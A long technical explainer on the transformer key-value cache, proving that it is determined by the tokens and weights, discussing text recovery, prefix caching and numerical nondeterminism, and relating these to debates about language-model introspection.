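# The key-value cache as a function of the preceding tokens, and what this means for a language model's access to its own earlier states

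## What a language model keeps from earlier tokens

A transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all current large language models, stores intermediate results as it processes a text so that it doesn't have to reprocess the earlier part for every new word. This store is called the key-value cache. Engineers know it mainly for how much memory it takes up on the machines that run the model. The cache is also relevant to what a model can use, besides the words themselves, when it answers a question about something it wrote earlier.

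### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens: whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google DeepMind, has a vocabulary of about 262,000 entries, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). The sequence of tokens up to a given position is called the token prefix. The user's question, the operator's hidden instructions and the model's own answer so far are all part of the same sequence. The model uses the prefix to compute the probability of each vocabulary entry being the next token. A separate sampling step then picks one entry, the program appends it to the sequence, and the process repeats.

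The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. The language part of Gemma 3 4B has about 3.9 billion of them. They stay fixed while the model is in use, so anything the model keeps from earlier in a conversation must be stored elsewhere.

For each token position, the model starts by looking up the token's vector, which is a list of numbers. In Gemma 3 4B, this vector has 2,560 numbers and passes through 34 layers, according to *gm.nn.Gemma3_4B*, a settings page in Google DeepMind's documentation for its Gemma software. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector's passage through the layers as a residual stream. Each layer multiplies the vector by some of the layer's weights, computes something from the result, and adds its output back to the vector. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the token's original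 vector and everything the earlier layers have added. What one layer adds remains available to later layers unless one of them subtracts it.

Each position has one such stream, so a text of a thousand tokens has a thousand vectors, which all pass through the same 34 layers. "Internal state" here means these vectors and what the layers compute from them.

Each transformer layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part works on each position separately, so only attention lets positions affect one another. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers, and therefore no attention, can at best learn which token tends to follow which.

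### Attention and the causal mask

Attention moves information from one position's residual stream to another's. At each layer the model multiplies the vector $x_j$ at position $j$ (after rescaling it) by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query $q_j$, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The query determines what kind of information position $j$ takes in from earlier positions. The key determines which queries match position $j$, and the value is what a later position receives if its query matches. Gemma and many other models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position number, so that the match can depend on the distance between positions.

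To update position $i$, the model compares its query with the key of each position $j$ it may read. It turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key. Suppose the third token of a text gets scores of 2, 1 and 0 against the first token, the second and itself. The weights are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so about two thirds of what this step brings in comes from the first token's value. A layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own matrices. To save memory, Gemma 3 4B has eight sets of queries per layer but only four sets of keys and values, each shared by two sets of queries.

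The condition $j \le i$ in the sums is the causal mask, which means each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) explains that programs enforce the mask by setting the score for any later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. Because the mask applies at every layer, appending a token to a text cannot change anything the model computed at earlier positions, and caching depends on this. For example, the keys and values of the first hundred tokens are the same whether the text stops there or continues for another ten thousand.

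Attention at each layer reads only that layer's keys and values. At layer 20, these are computed from the residual streams entering that layer, so a later position can read what the first 19 layers computed at an earlier position. It can then carry this information up through its remaining layers, where further positions can read it. No attention layer comes after the top layer, so what the top layer adds at an earlier position affects only the probabilities for the next token.

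### Prefill, decoding and what the program stores

All the tokens in a user's prompt are available from the start, so the hardware can process them in parallel. In this phase, called prefill, the model computes keys and values for every prompt token at every layer in a single pass, while the causal mask keeps each position from attending to later ones. The model then decodes one token at a time. At each step, it takes the newest token as input and computes one new query, key and value for it at each layer. It compares the query with the keys of all positions so far, including the new one, and uses the results to weight the corresponding values. After the last layer, the model outputs probabilities for the next token, and the program samples one. The sampled token has no keys or values until the next step, when it becomes the input.

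A program could generate text without storing key-value pairs by running the entire text through the model again at each step. The results would be the same in principle, but this would take far more computation. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 500, the model would process 1,000 positions to get the first token of the answer, 1,001 to get the second, and so on up to 1,499, for a total of 624,750. If the pairs are stored, it processes only 1,499. Xiao and Zhu point out that a key-value pair remains useful in all later steps, so it is better to keep it than to compute it again. The structure that holds these pairs is the key-value cache, or cache for short, and each decoding step appends one set of entries to it.

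A serving program needs to keep only the keys and values from earlier tokens. The model uses a position's query only to update that position, so the query isn't needed later. After each step, the program ordinarily also discards the attention weights, the intermediate results of the feed-forward layers and the residual stream vectors. The cache therefore holds only part of the model's earlier internal state.

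The cache saves arithmetic but increases memory traffic. Prefill mostly keeps the processors busy with multiplication, whereas decoding each new token takes relatively little arithmetic but requires reading the whole cache. The size of the cache therefore matters, and Xiao and Zhu class decoding as limited by memory rather than by computing power.

### The size of the cache in one model

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, work the sum out for Gemma 3 4B. Each token needs a key and a value (2), at each of 34 layers, for each of 4 heads, with 256 numbers apiece, at 2 bytes per number:

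$$2 \times 34 \times 4 \times 256 \times 2 = 139{,}264 \text{ bytes} \approx 136 \text{ KB per token.}$$

At each layer, the cache stores 2,048 numbers per token, fewer than the 2,560 in the residual stream from which the model computes them. Across all layers, the cache entries for one token take up more than 1.1 million bits. Only 18 bits are needed to identify the token itself, because Gemma 3's vocabulary has 262,144 (2^18) entries in the library's settings.

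The full 136 KB per token is an upper limit for older text, because Gemma 3 restricts most of its layers to a sliding window. In the 4B model, 29 of the 34 layers let a position read only the most recent 1,024 tokens, while the other five, the global layers, let it read all earlier tokens. Once a token has left the window, later positions can read only its entries in the global layers, which take 20 KB. A program saves memory only if it discards the unreadable entries. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* lists the 4B model's memory use as 8.0 GB for the weights alone and 12.7 GB with the cache for a text of 32,768 tokens. The difference of 4.7 GB is close to 139,264 bytes times 32,768, or 4.56 GB, so the report seems to count every layer at full length. A program that discarded the unreadable entries would need about 0.8 GB for the cache.

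Newer and larger models need more memory for the cache, even with such memory-saving methods. *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026) gives a cache size of 2.50 GiB for a single request of 32,768 tokens to Gemma 4 31B, counting only the model's ten global layers.

### Two claims about earlier states

After a language model has written a page of text, the machine running it usually also holds tens or hundreds of megabytes of keys and values computed along the way. People disagree about the significance of this stored data. A case in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) illustrates the disagreement. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and then for a description of its creative process. Gemini described six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and mentioned reading the poem aloud several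 times, which it had no means of doing. They concluded that the account was most likely an imitation of how human writers talk about their work. Any such account, even a truthful one, raises the more basic question of whether the computation that produced the poem was still available in any form when the model began to describe it.

One view is that the internal state behind a token is gone once the model writes the token. On this view, only the words remain, so a model that explains its own poem can consult nothing more than any other reader can.

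The opposing claim is that attention gives later tokens access to earlier states. While the model writes its explanation, every layer at every new position can read keys and values from the positions where the model composed the poem, and these contain results of processing that never appeared as words.

Both sides can accept that the cache is computed from the text, though this complicates the matter. Running the same weights over the same tokens again produces the same keys and values, apart from rounding differences. What information the cache contains is therefore best treated as a separate question from what finished computation it makes available, since answering one does not necessarily answer the other.

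The dispute is about self-access, which here means a model's ability to use its own internal states, present or earlier, in what it says about itself. For a model to use a state in this sense, its report must meet two of the criteria for introspective awareness in Lindsey (2026), *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The report must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different report, and the state must influence the report inside the network, not through text the model has already produced. Lindsey also requires that the report be accurate and that the model represent the state as one of its own before putting it into words, but self-access requires neither.

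Self-access also leaves open whether a model can learn about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, hold that a model introspects only if its way of learning about those states is more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeper's temperature. If the sleeper wakes, looks at the thermometer and correctly reports a fever, the sleeper is not introspecting, because anyone else could have read the thermometer just as well.

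Each decoding step receives only the newest token and the cache from earlier steps, so an earlier internal state can affect a later self-report only through the words or the cache. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) relied on this in an experiment in *Latent Introspection*. They altered a model's activations only while it was computing the cache for an opening exchange whose wording they had fixed beforehand, so any later detection of the change had to rely on the stored keys and values.

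## Why the cache can be rebuilt from the tokens and the weights

In an ordinary transformer, the token prefix and the weights determine every number in the cache, apart from rounding differences. Running the model over the same tokens again (called recomputation here) therefore restores the cache, up to those differences.

### A model small enough to work by hand

Suppose the state at each position is a single number and the model ignores position. Token A starts with the value 2, B with 4, C with 6 and D with 8. A layer adds to each state the average of that state and the states at all earlier positions. This average stands in for attention that gives every position equal weight.

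For the text "A B", layer one turns A's state into 2 + 2 = 4 and B's into 4 + (2 + 4)/2 = 7. Appending C gives C a state of 6 + (2 + 4 + 6)/3 = 10, but A and B stay at 4 and 7, because neither of their averages includes C. A second layer does the same to the new numbers:

| Text | Starting values | After layer one | After layer two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B | 2, 4 | 4, 7 | 8, 12.5 |
| A B C | 2, 4, 6 | 4, 7, 10 | 8, 12.5, 17 |
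| D B | 8, 4 | 16, 10 | 32, 23 |

In the last row, D replaces A, and B's state after layer one rises from 7 to 10 even though B is the same token. An entry therefore depends on the whole prefix up to its position, not only on its own token.

### The proof

The same reasoning works for a real transformer. Let $t_1, \dots, t_n$ be the tokens, and let $x_i^{(\ell)}$ be the residual stream vector at position $i$ after $\ell$ layers. For every position and layer, $x_i^{(\ell)}$ depends only on the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_i$ and the weights. The proof is by induction over layers.

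Before layer one, $x_i^{(0)}$ is the vector stored in the weights for token $t_i$. Some models add a learned vector for position $i$, which is also part of the weights. The claim therefore holds for $\ell = 0$.

Suppose that after layer $\ell$, the vector $x_i^{(\ell)}$ at each position $i$ depends only on $t_1, \dots, t_i$ and the weights. The next layer computes a query, a key and a value at each position from that position's vector, the weights and the position number. To update position $i$, attention combines the query at $i$ with the keys and values of positions 1 to $i$, none of which depend on tokens after $t_i$. The feed-forward part then acts on each position separately. So $x_i^{(\ell+1)}$ also depends only on $t_1, \dots, t_i$ and the weights, and the argument repeats up to the top layer. The model computes every cached key and value from these vectors, so later tokens cannot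 change any entry in the cache.

Pakniyat (2026) treats language models as control systems and proves the result in matrix form for a model built like GPT-2. Appending a token adds one row and one column to the table of attention scores. The causal mask blanks out the new column for every earlier row, so those rows give the same output as before. Pakniyat also proves that the old cache and the newest token are enough to compute the new cache and the next-token probabilities, with the same result as a full rerun.

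The proof doesn't depend on how the tokens arrived, so prefill and decoding give the same entries. A cache rebuilt a year later also has the same entries as the live cache, the one kept from the original generation. This remains true with random sampling, because a random draw affects the cache only through the token it selects, and that token is part of the prefix.

Information theory has a compact way to write the result. The conditional entropy $H(X \mid Y)$ measures, in bits, how much remains uncertain about $X$ for someone who knows $Y$, and it is zero when $Y$ determines $X$. Hence

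$$H(\text{cache} \mid \text{tokens}, \text{weights}) = 0.$$

At 18 bits per token, a text of a thousand tokens takes up about 2 KB. Gemma 3 4B builds 139 MB of cache from that text, but for someone who has the weights, the cache contains no more information than the text itself. The rest is the result of computation, and this comparison doesn't measure how useful that result is.

### What the proof assumes

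The weights must be the same in both runs, because even slightly different weights generally produce different keys and values from the same text.

The positions and the mask must match too. According to *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (Zhang, 2026), a program that loads a stored cache and continues from it has to number the new tokens from the point where the stored text ends and let them attend to all of that text. If it omits either step, the output diverges from that of a full run.

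The result also requires that nobody interferes with the activations or the stored entries. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues deliberately interfered in their experiment, so rerunning the model on the text alone would not have reproduced the altered entries.

Finally, the proof assumes exact arithmetic. Real hardware rounds its results, and the rounding depends on the order of operations, so two runs can differ slightly even when everything else is equal.

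### Tests on six models

Qasim and colleagues tested recomputation on six open models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, among them Gemma 3 4B. They start from the equations by which a layer makes the key and value for position $i$:

$$k_i = R_i\, N(x_i)\, W_K, \qquad v_i = N(x_i)\, W_V$$

Here $x_i$ is the residual stream vector entering the layer, $N$ rescales it, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the layer's key and value matrices, and $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$. Everything on the right except $x_i$ is fixed in advance, so they conclude that a layer's keys and values have zero conditional entropy given the residual stream. The residual stream is itself an internal state, but the induction above shows that the tokens and the weights determine it.

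One test applied the equations to the recorded vectors entering each layer and compared the results with the cache. The two matched exactly in every layer with full attention. This is a weak test, since it repeats the same operations on the same inputs.

In a second test, which started from the text, each model generated 30 tokens with its cache and then 30 tokens without one, by running the entire text through the model again at every step. Both runs used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token and so removes the randomness of sampling. All six models produced the same 30 tokens both ways, and took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long without the cache. This is modest evidence, because the test used only one prompt, a request to explain why the sky is blue, and identical tokens can hide small differences in the underlying probabilities. The main support for the claim is the proof,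 and the test shows that ordinary software behaves accordingly.

### Whether one vector per token is enough

Qasim and colleagues propose saving memory by discarding each older token's keys and values and keeping one residual stream vector, which in Gemma 3 4B takes 5 KB instead of 136 KB. They say this single vector serves all layers, but their own equations don't support that as stated, because the keys of layer 20 are computed from the vector that enters layer 20. A program that has only the vector entering layer one must run the first 19 layers to get that vector, and each of them includes attention over earlier positions.

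In the toy model, B's starting value of 4 doesn't determine its state after layer one, which is 7 or 10 depending on whether A or D came before it. One vector per token is enough only if the program keeps a vector for every token in the prefix and reruns the layers over all of them. If those vectors are the ones entering layer one, storing them amounts to storing the text in a bulkier form, because they are looked up directly from the tokens.

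*AnchorKV* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that includes three of the same researchers, works out how much computation and memory this takes. With one stored vector per token, restoring the cache of a 32-layer model means rerunning 31 layers over the whole prefix. Storing a vector for every layer avoids the rerun, but in Gemma 3 4B it takes 170 KB per token, more than the cache it replaces. *AnchorKV* proposes a compromise, which is to store vectors only every few layers and rerun the layers in between. In an eight-layer model with vectors stored at the first and fifth layers, six layers must be rerun.

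They also tried using a stored vector directly at deeper layers, without the rerun, and got wrong keys and values in all 34 applicable tests. With the rerun, the restored caches of nine models matched the originals exactly at every layer, as did the probabilities at each of the next 30 steps. These exact matches are stronger evidence than matching tokens, but they occur only when the rerun repeats the original order of operations. Qasim and colleagues found that rebuilding the entries of 500 tokens took as little as a fifth of the time needed to read them from memory. That speed advantage needs a similar correction, because their calculation of the work involved covers only the multiplication by the key and value matrices, not the rerun of earlier layers.

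### Recovering the text from the state

The text can also be recovered from the complete cache. The first layer's keys and values for each token are computed from that token's own vector, before attention mixes in information from other tokens. Someone with the weights can therefore compute the first-layer value for each of Gemma 3's 262,144 vocabulary entries and look up every token of the text in that table. As long as no two entries have identical values, this recovers the whole text, so the cache and the text contain the same information for anyone who has the weights.

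*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2026) proves that language models are almost surely injective, meaning that any two different prompts produce different vectors at the last position after the top layer. That single vector therefore identifies the entire prompt.

"Almost surely" means with probability one, as the toy model illustrates. In that model, the texts "A B" and "D A" both end in the state 7, since 2 + (8 + 2)/2 is also 7. If the layer added $w$ times the average instead of exactly one times the average, the two texts would end in $4 + 3w$ and $2 + 5w$, which are equal only when $w = 1$. A weight drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being exactly 1.

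The general proof has the same structure. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their final vectors is a real-analytic function of the weights, a very smooth kind of function that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different vectors. There are finitely many prompts up to a maximum length, so the sets of weights where the distance is zero still have no volume when combined across all pairs, and randomly chosen starting weights avoid them with probability one. Nikolaou and colleagues also prove that gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't move the weights into those sets.

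One possible exception is that two vocabulary entries have the same vector, in which case the model can't tell them apart. Another follows from the attention formula and applies to models that encode position only by rotating queries and keys. If a text consists of one token repeated, all its values are identical, and any weighted average of them is that same value. The final vector is therefore the same for one copy of the token as for five. A start marker in front of the text, which many models use, removes this exception. The proof sketch by Nikolaou and colleagues uses a learned vector for each position to separate prompts of different lengths, and models that only rotate queries and keys don't have these vectors. The caches for the two texts still differ, because the first has one set of entries and the second has five.

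In practice, collisions seem to be very rare. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the final vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in several models and found no collisions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair in the last layer was 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. For two models, they also took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, appended every vocabulary entry to each, and found no collisions among the more than 343 billion resulting pairs per model.

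von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the theorem to each layer separately and spells out its limits. It treats weights and states as real numbers with unlimited precision, and leaves out common training practices such as clipping and low-precision updates. When von Strauss rounded the states of Llama and Qwen models to 8 bits, no sampled prompts collided, but at 4 bits a small number did. Nikolaou and colleagues saw no collisions in models with 4-bit weights. The two findings are compatible, because rounding the weights only produces a slightly different model, whereas rounding the states can merge two that were close together.

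Injectivity guarantees that the text can be recovered in principle, but not in a reasonable time. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the text from the vectors at all positions of one layer. Starting at the first position, it runs the model on candidate tokens until it finds the one whose vector matches. It then moves to the second position, with the recovered token as the prefix, and continues to the end. For a text of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ entries, this takes at most $T \times V$ trials, whereas trying whole texts would take up to $V^T$.

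The algorithm recovered every token from 100 GPT-2 Small prompts of 20 tokens each. It took 28 seconds per prompt on average when it used gradients to choose promising candidates, and more than an hour when it tried candidates in random order. For privacy purposes, anyone who obtains a user's cache and the model's weights should therefore be treated as having the user's text. Recovering the text efficiently from the last vector alone remains an open problem.

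### Prefix caching

Companies that run language models rely on the cache being a function of the text. Many requests begin with the same tokens, such as an operator's instructions or the earlier turns of a conversation. With prefix caching, a server keeps the cache for those tokens and reuses it when another request begins with them.

vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, a design page for an open-source serving program, explains how the program finds reusable entries. It divides the cache into blocks of a fixed number of tokens and labels each block with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the block's own tokens and the label of the block before it. The label therefore depends on every token from the start of the text. In the toy model, this is what stops a server from using B's state after A, which is 7, in a text where B follows D and the state should be 10. With blocks of four tokens,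 two requests that share their first ten tokens can share two blocks, because the third block contains a difference.

The labels also identify other things the cache depends on. vLLM adds the identity of any LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour. For a prompt with an image, it adds a hash of the image, because the token list contains only identical placeholders where the image goes. "Tokens" in the formula above must therefore include every input the model receives. The label doesn't need to record which conversation first produced a block, and according to vLLM, reuse doesn't change the model's outputs. A conversation can continue from keys and values that the server computed for someone else's request, if the text is the same and the operator allows sharing.

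Commercial services follow the same rule. OpenAI says its prompt cache stores keys and values, not tokens, and it requires the entire prefix to match. Because of this requirement, reuse varies greatly with the kind of text. *Not All Tokens Are Worth Caching* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports reuse rates of 92.3% for system prompts, which contain the operator's standing instructions, and 2.2% for the models' written-out reasoning, which rarely repeats word for word.

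Zhang tested cache reuse on Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model. A run that loaded a stored cache produced the same 24 greedy tokens as a run that processed the text from scratch. For a text of 3,774 tokens, processing from scratch took 14.7 seconds, while one step from a cache already in memory took 0.3 seconds. Zhang also explains why reuse works only for prefixes. If a program computes the caches of two passages separately and joins them, the second passage's entries contain nothing from the first, so they differ from those of a normal run.

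### Sliding windows and recurrent layers

The induction carries over to other designs, but the converse may not. In Gemma 3's sliding-window layers, Qasim and colleagues failed to rebuild the keys from the residual stream, and their cache-free procedure cut the 4B model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 49.2% to 25.0%, about chance level. They attributed the mismatch in the keys to missing position numbers. Li and colleagues stored those numbers, rotated the keys by the angles that these layers use, and got an exact match, so the entries were still a function of the tokens and their positions. Recurrent layers lose more, because they replace the growing list of keys and values with a fixed-size state that the model overwrites at each token. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past*, write the update as $S_t = \mathcal{A}_t(S_{t-1}) + B_t$,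 where both $\mathcal{A}_t$ and $B_t$ come from the layer's input at token $t$. The state is therefore also a function of the prefix, with zero conditional entropy given the tokens and the weights. But the model can't recover an earlier state from it, and the influence of old tokens fades. Liu and colleagues approximated such states by replaying only a recent stretch of the inputs, and three models kept 91.4% to 100% of their average benchmark quality. According to *FrontierReplay* (2026), current model families combine recurrent and attention layers because fixed-size states have limited exact recall. Qwen3.5, for example, has three recurrent layers for each attention layer. In such a hybrid, the text determines the whole stored state, but only the attention layers keep separate entries for each token.

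## How rounding, batching and quantization make a rebuilt cache differ

The proof that the tokens and weights determine the cache assumes exact arithmetic, but chips round numbers. When a program rebuilds a cache, it often adds numbers in a different order than was used for the original. The two caches then differ slightly, and sometimes the model writes different text as a result.

### Why the order of addition matters

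FP16, a common 16-bit number format, keeps 11 significant binary digits. Between 2,048 and 4,096 it can represent only even numbers. The sum 2,048 + 1 falls exactly halfway between two of them, and the standard rounding rule sends it back to 2,048. Adding another 1 has the same result. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, which the format can add to 2,048 without loss:

$$(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048, \qquad 2048 + (1 + 1) = 2050.$$

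Many language models run in BF16, another 16-bit format, which covers a wider range of values but keeps only 8 significant binary digits, so the same problem appears at 256. FP32, which uses 32 bits, keeps 24 binary digits, and the problem first appears at 16,777,216.

A transformer mostly computes long sums. In Gemma 3 4B, each number in a key or value is a sum of 2,560 products. Chips often keep the running total in a longer format and round to 16 bits only at the end, which makes the errors smaller than in the example but doesn't remove them. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different results.

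### Where the order changes

The order in which a graphics processor (GPU) adds up results changes because the software uses different routines, or kernels, for inputs of different sizes. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that the GPU runs thousands of calculations at once and adds up the results in whatever order they finish. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same GPU gives the same bits every time, and a language model's ordinary computation uses no operation whose order depends on which core finishes first.

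*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens. When a GPU has many rows of numbers to process, each core can compute a whole sum alone. When there are few rows, some cores would sit idle, so the kernel splits each sum into parts, gives the parts to different cores and adds the partial results. For the numbers 2,048, 1 and 1, a single core adding from left to right gets 2,048. If one core takes the first number and another adds the other two, the combined result is 2,050.

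The size of the input changes in ordinary use. Decoding processes one new position at a time, whereas prefill processes many together, so different kernels can compute the keys and values for the same token. Serving programs also batch several users' requests together, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. In most models, the content of the other requests doesn't affect the result, but their number can change the rounding. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), varying batches and the prefix cache both make SGLang, an open-source serving program, give varying answers even with greedy decoding.

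The hardware matters too. A large model can run on several GPUs that each compute part of a sum, so the number of GPUs affects how the software splits it. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that GPU types differ in the kernels they use and in how their matrix units round. They searched for the fastest kernel settings for nine input shapes on three GPU types, and the settings matched across all three types for only three shapes. Repeating the search on a single GPU changed the result for one shape, because two settings were almost equally fast.

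Some apparent hardware differences come from differences in the input tokens. The standard prompt template of Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so tests run on different days use different text. Cooper and colleagues found that this alone produced divergence of up to 37.6% between GPUs that would otherwise have agreed.

All these circumstances affect the execution path, meaning the order and grouping in which the hardware carries out the arithmetic.

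### Expert routing

In mixture-of-experts models, the feed-forward part of a layer consists of many alternative networks (experts), and a small router sends each token to the few experts that score highest for it. When scores are close, rounding can send a token to a different expert, which may change the result by much more than the last digit.

Some programs also limit how many tokens each expert processes from one batch. Suppose an expert has room for four tokens, and six tokens from three users score highest for it. Two of them must skip that expert or go to another, and which two can depend on what the other users wrote. A rebuilt cache could then differ even with exact arithmetic, because the proof requires the feed-forward part to act on each position separately, and here it doesn't. During prefill, a later token could take a place from an earlier token in the same text. In programs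 without such a limit, only the rounding differences remain.

### Quantized weights and quantized caches

Quantization stores numbers in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, to save memory. Quantized weights are just a different set of weights, so the proof still applies to them.

A quantized cache adds a rounding step to every stored key and value. Suppose the format allows only multiples of 0.25. An entry of 0.61 becomes 0.5 and an entry of 0.63 becomes 0.75, so a difference of 0.02 between two execution paths grows to 0.25. More often, two nearby values round to the same number and the difference disappears.

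The timing of the rounding also matters. During decoding, each new token reads the rounded entries of earlier tokens. A prefill pass may instead use full-precision entries throughout and round them only for storage. The rebuilt cache then differs from the live one even if the arithmetic is otherwise exact, because later tokens have read different numbers. A faithful rebuild has to round at the same points as the original run.

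### Effects on the text

A rounding difference usually leaves the most probable token unchanged, but it can change which token that is when two candidates are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two runs of the same prompt that separate at such a point. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one token differs, the two runs compute every later token from different prefixes.

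They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics and programming problems, using greedy decoding. Each test ran in 12 configurations, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The largest effects were in models that write out long reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the standard deviation across configurations was:

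| Number format | Accuracy (percentage points) | Answer length (tokens, average per problem) |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 9.15 | 9,190 |
| FP16 | 5.74 | 5,990 |
| FP32 | 0 | 0 |

The accuracy figure looks dramatic partly because each problem on this small test counts for 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32. More than 90% of its BF16 answers still differed somewhere between configurations, compared with 2.2% in FP32, so most changes to the text left the score nearly the same.

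Gond and colleagues processed 350 requests with Llama 3.1 8B, first one at a time and then in changing batches, to measure how long the outputs stayed identical. The two outputs for a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, then quickly diverged.

### Decoding with and without a cache

These tests varied the hardware and the batches. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) kept both fixed and compared ordinary cached decoding with a procedure that recomputes the whole text at every step. It used three models, 700 school mathematics problems, three ways of choosing tokens and five random seeds, giving 31,500 pairs of runs. In FP16, the two runs in every pair produced different text. In an FP32 control with 600 problems per model, no tokens differed.

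The control supports the view that rounding causes the divergence, but the size of the FP16 effect is harder to trust. Chodavarapu and Xu measured it with the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical. It averages between 10.7 and 12.8 in the main results, but only about 0.11 in the control's FP16 runs. The main figures probably include many steps after the texts had separated, when the two runs were continuing different sentences. Chodavarapu and Xu say FP32 reduces the divergence by more than eight orders of magnitude, but this compares the FP16 figure from the main results with the FP32 figure from the control. Within the control, the reduction is about four-million-fold. Most pairs of runs also differed at the first generated token, much earlier than the typical split in the tests by Gond and colleagues, which suggests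 that something besides ordinary rounding may have contributed.

Cached runs scored higher than uncached runs in eight of nine conditions, which Chodavarapu and Xu take as a sign of systematic bias. However, a limit of 128 tokens may have cut some answers short, and accuracy never exceeded 6.6% in any condition. They also copied residual stream vectors from the cached runs into the uncached ones, but this did not remove the difference. They inferred that the difference must lie in the cache and proposed swapping the cache itself as the next experiment.

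### Live caches against rebuilt ones

Lorup (2026), in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, carried out that experiment and also directly compared live and rebuilt caches. The model, a 14-billion-parameter descendant of Qwen2.5, writes three separate lines of reasoning, merges them and then answers. Lorup stopped it at the start of the merge on each of 200 difficult science questions. The model then continued either from its live cache or from a cache rebuilt from the same tokens in one prefill pass. Each version had a duplicate that always matched it exactly, so random variation between runs can't explain any difference between the two versions.

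In BF16, 166 of the 200 continuations differed. To test the role of precision, Lorup then fixed the 200 prefixes, which were between 1,025 and 5,080 tokens long, and built each cache in two ways, token by token and in one pass. Both number formats used the same prefixes:

| Token-by-token cache against one-pass cache, 200 prefixes | BF16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| Caches not bit-identical | 200 | 200 |
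| Median relative difference between caches | 1.2% | 0.0004% |
| Next token differs | 0 | 0 |
| Continuation differs | 166 | 0 |
| Final answer differs | 49 | 0 |
| Answer correct with one cache only | 20 | 0 |
| Correct answers, token by token / one pass | 93 / 95 | 92 / 92 |

The caches were never identical, even in FP32, but the FP32 differences were too small to change any token in the 200 cases. The true rate of cases with a changed token could still be as high as about 1.9%. In BF16, the first different token came a median of 88 tokens after the restart. Of the 20 questions whose result changed, nine were correct only with the token-by-token cache and 11 only with the one-pass cache. Rebuilding the cache therefore changed many individual answers but had no detectable effect on overall accuracy.

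Lorup also tested whether building a cache token by token reproduces a live one. For 12 questions, Lorup saved the cache from a new live run, then fed the same tokens back to the model one at a time. In all 12 cases, the two caches matched bit for bit at all 48 layers, and the continuations matched too. Having the program supply the reasoning tokens, instead of the model generating them, did not change any stored number, but processing the same tokens in one pass did.

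Lorup then took 24 prefixes whose continuations had differed and swapped the complete token-by-token cache with the one-pass cache, in both directions, keeping everything else the same. In all 24 cases, the model wrote the continuation that belonged to the new cache, whichever way the swap went. In eight cases where the continuations had agreed, the swap changed nothing. Because Lorup had picked the 24 cases for their differences, a second round used a later version of the model and 48 prefixes chosen without looking at the results. The continuations differed in 43 cases, and in all 43 the model again wrote the continuation that belonged to the new cache.

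The swaps are much stronger evidence than the earlier process of elimination. They show that the tiny differences in a cache are enough to determine which of two texts the model writes. They don't show which operation produced the differences, or whether they are in the keys or the values. Both versions of the model also come from one family, and all the main experiments used one type of GPU and greedy decoding.

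### Reused caches in serving programs

Serving programs that reuse the cache for a shared prefix face the same problem. In a conversation, the stored entries for the model's earlier answers come from decoding, while a program that starts afresh computes them by prefill. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect on 80 tasks in which a model calls software tools, with about ten requests per task. The server handled one request at a time, so batching could not affect the results. With reuse switched off, repeated runs produced identical tokens and reported probabilities.

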